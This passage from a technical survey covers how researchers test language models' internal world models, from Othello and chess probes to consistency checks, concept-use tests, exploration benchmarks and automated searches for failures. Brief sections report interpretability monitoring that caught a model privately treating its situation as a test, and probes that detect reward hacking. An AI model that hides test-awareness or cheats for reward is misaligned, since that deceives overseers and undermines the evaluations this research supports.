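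Li and colleagues used a different control, an untrained copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. On this copy, switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe barely reduced the lowest error rate, from 26.7% to 25.4%. On the trained network, the same switch reduced it from 20.4% to 1.7%. The untrained network's activations also record the moves, but the nonlinear probe evidently couldn't work out the board from them, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

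Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler explanation by probing for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of for its color.

| Method of predicting each square | Best accuracy at any layer |
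|---|---|
| Most common content of that square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A probe for color has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. The network encoded the board in a form that a linear probe could read, but the first linear probes were trained to predict color instead of ownership. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

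### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its record of the board by editing that record. They gave the network part of a game, chose one disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite color. If the network uses this record to predict moves, its predictions should be legal on the edited board, even where they would be illegal on the real one.

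They scored each edit by taking the network's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counting both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one wrong choice in every 17 positions, since each wrong choice counts as two errors. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit), so the network can't have been recalling games from its training.

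The edits by Nanda and colleagues were simpler. A linear probe supplies a direction $d$ in the space of activations for each label, and they just added some of it:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Both teams had to edit several layers, because changing only one leaves earlier information that later layers can use to undo the edit.

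This is strong evidence that the board affects the moves, but the board doesn't fully explain them. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a shortcut for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it apparently uses both the board and a shortcut.

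Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The layout can therefore be recovered from models other than Othello-GPT, but accuracy alone can't show that those models also use it.

### A board built from local rules

In 2024, another group examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT's layers to see how the model computes the board. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right. One rule was roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably hold the opponent's discs. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers correct the error.

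The network also seemed to choose moves with local rules. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the group found a neuron in the middle or later layers that was active almost exactly when that pattern, or another one permitting the same move, was on the board. Other neurons mostly tracked the move number, which helps predict which moves are legal because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

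Balogh and Jelasity cite this work as showing that the network's world model is fragmented, but a network that uses local rules may still follow a systematic method. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time over a 60-move game and has to do much of the work in parallel. A well-designed program that checked every line on the board simultaneously would also look like a large collection of local rules. The group behind the work couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

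A network that relies on local rules should have blind spots where its rules handle unusual arrangements of discs badly, even if a probe can read ordinary boards almost perfectly. The group suggested that such blind spots might explain Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves, but hadn't yet tested this.

### A readable board that chess models barely use

The chess study by Balogh and Jelasity is the main evidence against relying on probes. For each of their 24 models, they trained a linear probe to predict which of 12 kinds of piece, if any, stood on each square. On the standard model trained on Lichess games, the probe classified 97% of squares correctly, but empty squares inflated this figure. Accuracy was 92% when counting only squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one. For the standard model trained on 500,000 random games, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 84%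 to 60%.

The researchers then built an opponent that always chose the legal move that would make the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the models relied on the board as the probe reads it, this opponent should have provoked many illegal moves. But it won less often than an opponent playing at random. Against the standard model trained on 10 million random games, it won 54% of the time, while the random opponent won 67%. Against the Lichess model, after 60 unfamiliar opening moves, it won 25% of the time and the random opponent won 50%.

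When this opponent did provoke an illegal move, the board that the probe read usually didn't explain it. For the models trained on the three largest collections of games, only 2–19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board. For the models trained on 500,000 games, the share was 26–58%, so a misread board could account for many more of their mistakes. These percentages follow the table's caption, which fits the study's conclusion; the study's text describes the ratio the other way round.

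Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients. One is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probe's error, and the other is the direction that would most increase the model's error in predicting the next token. If the probe and the model's prediction depend on the same features, the two directions should be similar. The cosine distance between them, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.97 and 1.00 for every model. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space would be about as far apart.

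Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves made the board almost perfectly readable but barely changed how the model played. The Lichess model's share of legal moves in ordinary games went from 99.85% to 99.83%. After 60 unfamiliar moves, the strongest attack still won 80% of games, down from 86%. The random opponent's success in those games fell more, from 50% to 34%, so the extra training may help somewhat in strange positions, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

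### Why Othello and chess may differ

The biggest difference may be which layers the researchers studied. In Othello, they edited the board across several layers, early enough for later layers to use the new version. The chess probes read only the last layer, whose activations feed directly into the token prediction, so any reasoning from the board to a move has to happen earlier. A model could use the board in its middle layers and have only an unused copy left at the end, which would explain the perpendicular gradients.

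The attack on the probe is also an imperfect test of whether the model uses the board state it tracks. It can raise the probe's error on a rook in the corner, which may have nothing to do with the next move. A more direct test would be to edit the model's representation of a relevant piece in the middle layers and check the model's reply.

The Othello editing experiments measure average errors over a set of positions, whereas the chess opponents search for a single illegal move in a long game. A model could use its board almost all the time and still lose most games to such an opponent. Chess is also harder to track, because each square has 13 possible contents instead of three, and whether a player can castle depends on earlier moves that the board doesn't show.

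In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found evidence that the chess engine Leela internally represents good future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves.

Balogh and Jelasity say their main limitation is that they relied on one architecture, although their overall finding about illegal moves also held for a second architecture. Their results justify distrusting a probe of the last layer as a measure of soundness, but they don't show that chess models never use an internal board.

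### A procedure for testing use

These experiments suggest a way to test whether a model uses some part of the state:

1. **Choose a variable that should change the answer.** Write down what the model should do differently for each value. Try more than one description of the variable, as with "black" and "mine".
2. **Train a simple probe at every layer.** Test it on whole sequences that it hasn't seen, and score the difficult cases separately so that empty squares can't hide mistakes about pieces.
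3. **Run controls.** Train the same probe on an untrained network and on arbitrary labels, and compare it with a guess based only on how common each value is.
4. **Edit the variable.** Check that the output changes to what the new state requires. A random push of the same size is a useful comparison, because any large enough disturbance will change some outputs.
5. **Predict failures and look for them.** Find cases where the probe reads the wrong state, and check whether the model makes the mistakes that this state would imply.

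For the last step, suppose a tester has 1,000 chess positions and the probe misreads a relevant piece in 100 of them. If the model plays an illegal move in 40 of those 100 positions (40%) but in only 9 of the other 900 (1%), the probe's errors are a useful warning of illegal moves. If most of the 40 moves would be legal on the misread board, that board is a good explanation for them. If the two failure rates are about the same, the probe is of little use for finding the model's limits, however accurate it is.

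### Reading large models in 2025 and 2026

Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and tracks one small world. Leading language models are much larger, and two major research teams have moved away from trying to explain such models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends choosing a concrete problem, trying the simplest methods first, including probes, and designing new methods only when those fail.

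A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms and now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defense. They are increasingly needed because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

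*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a description in ordinary words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to choose a variable in advance. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test but didn't say so.

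The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Even a true description, like an accurate probe, can identify something that has no effect on the answer.

The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's tools, reads out concepts at a model's intermediate layers. It estimates how small changes in activations there affect later ones and averages these estimates over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they describe this result as preliminary.

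Ordinary probes remain useful for narrower questions, such as whether a model is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior and lets the company's probes detect it in real time. Probes can be used for monitoring even if the signal doesn't cause the cheating, as long as it is present when the model cheats. But someone who wants to stop the cheating by editing the signal needs evidence that the signal causes it.

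Some researchers still hope for a much fuller understanding. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 Goodfire essay, argues that most neurons in modern models have understandable functions. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up that November by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also concludes that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

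According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they appear to, because someone could label nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain how thousands of them combine to produce one answer. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

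Even with good tools, large models are harder to test than Othello-GPT because the correct state is often unknown. No program can work out a patient's condition or the state of a business negotiation the way a short program can work out the Othello board after any list of moves. The Othello program gives researchers millions of labels for training a probe and an exact list of the moves that should follow an edit.

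## Testing a model where no complete rulebook exists

Medicine, law and ordinary conversation have no automaton to compare a model with. A tester often can't even tell whether a single answer is right, since two good doctors may disagree about what to do next.

Testers can find some errors without an answer key. They can check whether a model's answers contradict each other, or whether it misuses an idea it has explained. They can also watch how a model learns a small world built for the test, or infer from an agent's choices which outcomes it predicts.

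### Answers that have to fit together

Suppose a model recommends one drug dose for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, and twice as much for an otherwise identical patient who weighs 154 pounds. The two weights are the same, so a tester who knows no medicine can tell that at least one of the doses is wrong.

This is a consistency check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define one with two relations. Whenever some inputs satisfy a relation $P$, the correct answers must satisfy a relation $Q$. A model $f$ passes if

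$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

for all inputs. In the drug example, $P$ is "these describe the same patient" and $Q$ is "these are the same dose". The idea descends from compression, which requires a model to treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, but $Q$ doesn't have to be equality. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

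Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. The rules of chess are complete, but no person can reliably say how good a difficult position is, so nobody can grade Leela's evaluations one by one. These run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Without pawns or castling, a position is equally good for each player after the board is rotated or reflected. But when the researchers rotated or reflected 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When they swapped the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from real games, it changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4%.

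The large errors were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but many remained.

The researchers also found contradictions in language models of the time. GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, although records can't get worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

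A check is reliable only if the relation it tests always holds. For example, the right dose stays the same when a patient's weight is converted from pounds to kilograms, but it might change with the patient's age. Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that always hold, so that any violation of them was a real error. Looser relations would catch more errors, but someone would have to review each violation to see whether the model was actually wrong.

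### A worked example with probabilities

Forecasts suit this kind of test because the right answer is unknown until the event happens, while the rules of probability apply immediately. Suppose a model gives these three forecasts:

- A party has a 40% chance of winning an election.
- If it wins, a tax bill has a 50% chance of passing.
- The chance that the party wins and the bill passes is 30%.

The chance of both events must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. That is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so the third forecast should be 20% if the other two are right. The check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but it doesn't show which one, because the numbers would also fit if the party had a 60% chance of winning, or if the bill had a 75% chance of passing after a win.

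*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns ten such rules into automated tests. It compares violations of different rules by calculating the guaranteed profit a bettor could make by trading against the model's forecasts. Suppose the model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. If it had to trade at those odds, a bettor could sell it two tickets, one that pays $1 if the event happens, for 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, for 60 cents. The bettor would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, making 10 cents whatever happened.

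The researchers used a market in which prices move as people trade, which makes the profit smaller. The bettor pushes the two prices to about 45% and 55% and earns about one cent whatever happens. For an event $x$ and its opposite $\neg x$, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1 - F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1 - F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

where $F$ is the model's probability and the logarithm is natural. Forecasts of 50% and 51% give a profit of only a hundredth of a cent. This tolerance is useful, because a model often gives slightly different answers when someone asks the same question twice. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but they give a profit of nearly six cents.

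Paleka and colleagues counted a violation whenever the profit reached one cent. On questions from prediction websites, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, contradicted itself on 58% of pairs containing a question and its opposite, and on 56% of pairs containing the same question in different words. It did better on the rule that limits the probability that two events both happen, failing 24% of the time.

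### Consistent and still wrong

A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about important facts. If it has learned to label a dangerous drug as safe, it may give that answer however a doctor words the question, and its answers to related questions may all be consistent with the error.

The forecasting rules have an even simpler loophole. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can pass several checks by answering 50% to every question. By their definitions, it would pass seven of the ten. It would fail the rule in the election example (because $0.5 \times 0.5$ isn't 0.5), a longer version of that rule, and one that splits "either event" into separate cases.

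Still, some checks seem to track accuracy. The researchers compared violations with each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. Violations of the election rule had a correlation with error of 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The check on opposites was much less useful. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models with more contradictions tended to be somewhat more accurate. The comparison covered only eight underlying models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

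One experiment is a warning against relying on that correlation. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to better obey a chosen rule. The forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate. If a developer trains a model to pass consistency checks, passing them becomes weaker evidence that the model is right.

### Explaining a concept and then using it

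Teachers often take a good explanation as a sign that a student understands. This is usually reasonable, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake.

A language model may misunderstand in ways that no person would. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a set of questions a keystone if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept, and if no question in the set is unnecessary. Let $f$ be the model's interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. The model has potemkin understanding if

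$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in the keystone, but } f \neq f^*$$

The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were only facades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. They then asked the models to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit the concept. Economics PhD students wrote game theory examples, and behavioral scientists judged whether Reddit posts showed particular psychological biases.

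The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying figure is double the actual error rate, which was about 28%. A model can classify half the examples correctly by guessing, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. Failure rates for writing examples ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL.

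A stable misconception would produce some of these errors, as with the student's haikus. To test for inconsistency, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its output was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. The average across models was 0.22.

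### How much do the potemkin results prove?

One objection is that a definition is too weak a keystone, since students too can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by simulating a stricter keystone, which also required the model to classify several examples correctly. This improved later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

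Another objection is that the tasks may be too hard for people as well. The researchers answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Scores from people on the same tasks would be more convincing, especially for Reddit posts, where even experts may disagree. Some tasks also require skills beyond understanding the concept. A model reads text as tokens, which makes syllables and rhymes hard to detect, so a bad haiku may not show that the model misunderstands haikus.

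The researchers also built an automated version that needs no human labels. The model answers a benchmark question correctly, writes five related questions, answers those, and grades its own answers. It also writes slightly wrong answers and grades them, so that it can't score well by approving everything. The average failure rate was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is chance. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also approve wrong answers.

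When a model contradicts its own answer, it is safer to treat this as evidence of a mistake than of a misunderstood concept, because a slip in arithmetic or an ambiguous question can also cause the contradiction. The two automated tests rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the least coherent about their own examples, but they had two of the three lowest failure rates on the benchmark questions.

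These rates probably don't hold for current models, but the method still applies. A hospital could ask a model to explain when a drug is unsafe and then have it apply that explanation to patient records that doctors have already judged.

### Learning an unfamiliar world

Testers can also get around a missing rulebook by building a small world whose rules they know and the model doesn't. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose one such procedure, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The model first explores an environment freely, with no goal or reward, and can reset it to the starting position at any time. It chooses when to move on to a challenge in an altered version of the environment. The tester scores only what the model does in that challenge, so the model doesn't have to describe the rules in any particular format.

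AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 grid worlds, with colored cells that move, grow or react to clicks. Some resemble Atari games, and others imitate plants or sandcastles. Each world has three challenges, which makes 129 tasks:

- **Masked-frame prediction:** The model watches a sequence with part of the grid hidden, and picks what is behind the mask at the end from six options.
- **Change detection:** One of the rules changes during play, and the model has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
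- **Planning:** The model has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resets.

A cook who knows a kitchen well can similarly guess how done the food in a covered pot is, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan the steps of a meal.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading models of 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
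|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Overall, o3 scored 27.5%, Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%, and humans scored 90.2%. Opus 4.6 improved a lot at prediction and planning but not at noticing changes. Every model still failed all three tasks in twelve of the worlds.

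The human score on each task is the 80th-percentile result among about 20 people, not the average. The researchers chose it because some participants made little effort. On an all-or-nothing task, five successes out of 20 are enough for a perfect score. The models had one attempt at each task. A model that solved every task a quarter of the time would score about 25%, but could score close to 100% if it were scored the way people were. People are probably better than these models, but the gap of 50 points or more overstates the difference.

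Another problem with the planning scores is that reaching the goal isn't always evidence that a model has learned the rules. A program that pressed buttons at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, more often than any of the five original models. In nine worlds, the program always succeeded.

A low score isn't clear evidence that a model failed to learn the world either. A program that had the true rules of every world still did worse than people on all three types of task. It had to cope with randomness, and it could search only ten steps ahead when planning. A model could likewise learn a world correctly and then fail to use what it has learned.

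### How people and models explore

The exploration records are more useful for diagnosis than the scores. Resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and waiting to see what happened made up another eighth. For each of the five original models, the two together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset once in 31 of the 43 worlds.

People also used resets differently from the models. After a reset, they tended to repeat much of what they had just done, often with a small change. This is a good way to experiment, because if the result differs, the change probably caused it. The researchers measured how much of the sequence before a reset reappeared in the same order afterward. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

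The models therefore saw less of how each world worked, triggering between 69% and 83% of the rules while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people. Most of the models scored higher in worlds where they had triggered more rules. The study can't show that better use of resets would raise a model's score, because nobody made the models reset more often and compared the results.

Scores depended somewhat on the prompt. On 24 tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a version that an automated tool had rewritten to improve it. Across four prompts, o3 scored between 15% and 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 17% and 19%. No prompt was best for all three models. With so few tasks, some of these differences are surely due to chance, but a tester who tried only one prompt could easily rank the models wrongly.

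Opus 4.6 is the newest model in the study, and current models may do far better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores above 97% for several leading models of late 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, another test of learning unfamiliar games.

### Working backwards from an agent's choices

The last method starts with an agent that is already good at reaching goals. If it chooses well between two goals, its choice reveals which one it treats as more likely to be reached. Enough of these choices reveal the probabilities on which the agent bases them.

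Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose an agent controls a frog on slippery lily pads, and jumping right from pad 2 lands the frog on pad 3 with a probability of 70%. A tester who doesn't know this number can recover it as follows:

1. Offer the agent a choice of two goals over ten jumps from pad 2. One is to land on pad 3 at most $r$ times, and the other is to land there more than $r$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them.
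2. Start with $r = 0$ and raise it by one each time.
3. Note when the agent switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$".

With $r = 6$, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a good agent chooses it. With $r = 7$, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The tester can conclude that the probability of landing on pad 3 is between about 65% and 74%. More jumps would narrow the range. Repeating this for every pad and every jump gives a full model of the pond, without access to the agent's internal activity.

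The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let $\delta$ be the largest fraction by which its chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best possible chance, and let $n$ be the largest number of steps, or subgoals, in the goals it can handle. If $p$ is the true probability of some outcome and $\hat p$ is the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat p - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

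For $p = 0.7$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model of its world.

The theorem assumes that this world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and that its shortfall stays within $\delta$ on every goal up to the given length, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

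Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the recovered model leaves out

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an accident's probability is 0.1%, the probability recovered from the same agent with $n = 101$ could be off by almost 0.5 percentage points, about five times the true figure. An agent can therefore be very good at achieving its goals without having learned how likely a rare disaster is.

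The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. A recovered model shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. The procedure can also miss things that an agent has learned but fails to act on.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half, though the guaranteed accuracy is lower. For deterministic agents, much simpler goals are enough, such as choosing between several successes in a row and several failures in a row.

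Cifuentes also extends the theorem to worlds that the agent can't fully see. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices still reveal the true probabilities, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice. After that, it can move at random until the required events have happened, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. The guarantee disappears if the goals refer to what the agent can observe. This is a serious limitation in practice, because a doctor or a negotiator can usually judge success only by what they observe.

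Using the guarantee to find a model's limits is also circular, because it applies to agents that are already competent at a wide range of goals, and the tester is often trying to find out whether the model is. Richens and colleagues offer a partial solution. If the agent merely acts consistently with its own beliefs, right or wrong, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, and an expert could then check them for errors. But the tester would still need a list of states and a way to pose the same choice many times, and most conversations and legal cases have neither.

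### Choosing among the tests

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way | Errors that agree with each other |
| Explaining and using a concept | A concept with an accepted definition, and reliable judgments of examples | Errors on uses that nobody tested, and the difference between a slip and a misunderstanding |
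| Exploration | An interactive world that the tester can alter and reset | Errors about the real domain, and whether a failure comes from poor learning or poor planning |
| Recovery from choices | A competent agent, a list of states, and choices that the tester can repeat | Rare events, and knowledge that the agent doesn't act on |

For a medical or legal model, consistency checks are usually the best place to start because they take little effort and don't require an expert to know the right answer. Experts can then spend their time on the contradictions, where at least one answer must be wrong. Testing whether the model can use a concept takes more of their time because they have to judge the examples. Exploration tests make more sense for a model that will act in unfamiliar software. A tester can copy the software, change one of its rules and check whether the model detects the change.

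## Searching an open-ended domain for failures

Every test so far checks something the tester chose in advance, such as a drug dose or a rule of a small world. In an open-ended domain, many blind spots are in places nobody has thought to look, so a tester also needs a way to search for them.

Testing a model on a random sample of users' requests measures common failures well but usually misses rare ones. Suppose a model fails on one request in 10,000. A tester who checks 1,000 random requests has less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure ($1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$). But if users send ten million requests a day, the model will fail about 1,000 times a day.

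Benchmarks also miss blind spots, because people write the questions in advance and cover only the weaknesses they thought of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, add that users often run into failures no benchmark covers, and that new benchmarks are expensive to write and don't target any particular model.

A search can do better by using each result to decide what to try next. One way to state the goal is

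$$\max_{Q \subset \mathcal{X},\; |Q| \leq B} \;\bigl|\{\,k(x) : x \in Q,\; V(x) = 1,\; C(x) = 0\,\}\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the unlimited space of possible tasks, and $Q$ is the set of at most $B$ tasks that the tester tries. $V(x)$ is 1 if task $x$ is valid, $C(x)$ is 1 if the model gets it right, and $k(x)$ is the kind of failure. The tester wants to choose $Q$ to find as many kinds of failure on valid tasks as possible.

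Without the validity condition, a searcher could succeed by writing ambiguous questions or ones with a wrong answer key. It could also find one failure and produce a thousand copies by changing the names and numbers, which is why the count is of different kinds. Nobody can measure $k$ exactly, so search methods use substitutes, such as the similarity between questions.

### People as searchers

The first searches for failures were done by people. In 2011, Joshua Attenberg, Panagiotis Ipeirotis and Foster Provost described a game called Beat the Machine, in which they paid people to find web pages that a classifier would label wrongly. Players earned more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake, which encouraged them to look for unknown unknowns. A decade later, people used a platform called Dynabench to write questions that fooled current models, and those questions were used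 to build new benchmarks.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent search of this kind. In October 2025, students in a graduate AI course at the Swiss university EPFL each had to propose five questions that seemed easy for people but leading chatbots got wrong. The researchers cut about 287 questions to 235 by removing duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions too hard for people. One of the remaining questions is a familiar puzzle about taking socks from a drawer in a dark room, except that the light comes on. Others require a model to find a route through a drawn network or create an image with an exact number of objects.

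The researchers then tested 38 models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on text-only questions, with 84% and 83% correct. On questions that included a picture, they scored 59% and 67%. The best image generator got 55% of its tasks right. No model scored above about 57% on counting objects in pictures, though this category had only 21 questions.

Models with downloadable weights did worse than closed models that had similar scores on an index of ten established benchmarks. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimized some models for the skills that popular benchmarks test. If so, the benchmark scores overstate how well those models handle unusual tasks.

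Letting the models run Python code raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on text questions by 9 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 5. Models often wrote correct code and then gave it the wrong input, for example by miscopying a string. Someone who saw only the wrong answer might have mistaken this for a counting error.

GPT-5 was already available when the students wrote their questions, yet it answered 71% of the text questions correctly. That is surprisingly high for questions they chose because chatbots got them wrong. The students may have used other models or settings, but some of the original failures were probably slips that didn't recur. GPT-5.5 answered each text question four times and got about 10% of the questions wrong all four times. Those repeated failures are much better evidence of a blind spot than a single wrong answer in a chat.

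The collection is small, and some categories have very few questions. The students mostly targeted two leading models, so their questions may reflect those models' weaknesses and miss failures that only other models have. The researchers didn't measure how well people answer the questions, so the claim that the questions are easy relies on their own judgment. Now that the questions are public, developers can train on them.

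### A model that writes the tests

Lu and colleagues hand the search to an examiner model. Their method, Automated Capability Discovery, repeats four steps:

1. **Draw on the archive.** The program keeps every task it has accepted, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". It shows the examiner some earlier tasks and whether the tested model succeeded at them.
2. **Propose a task.** The examiner writes a short program containing two versions of a new task, the instructions for the tested model, and a way to score the answer. It then sees how the tested model did and can revise the task up to five times, to fix errors or adjust the difficulty.
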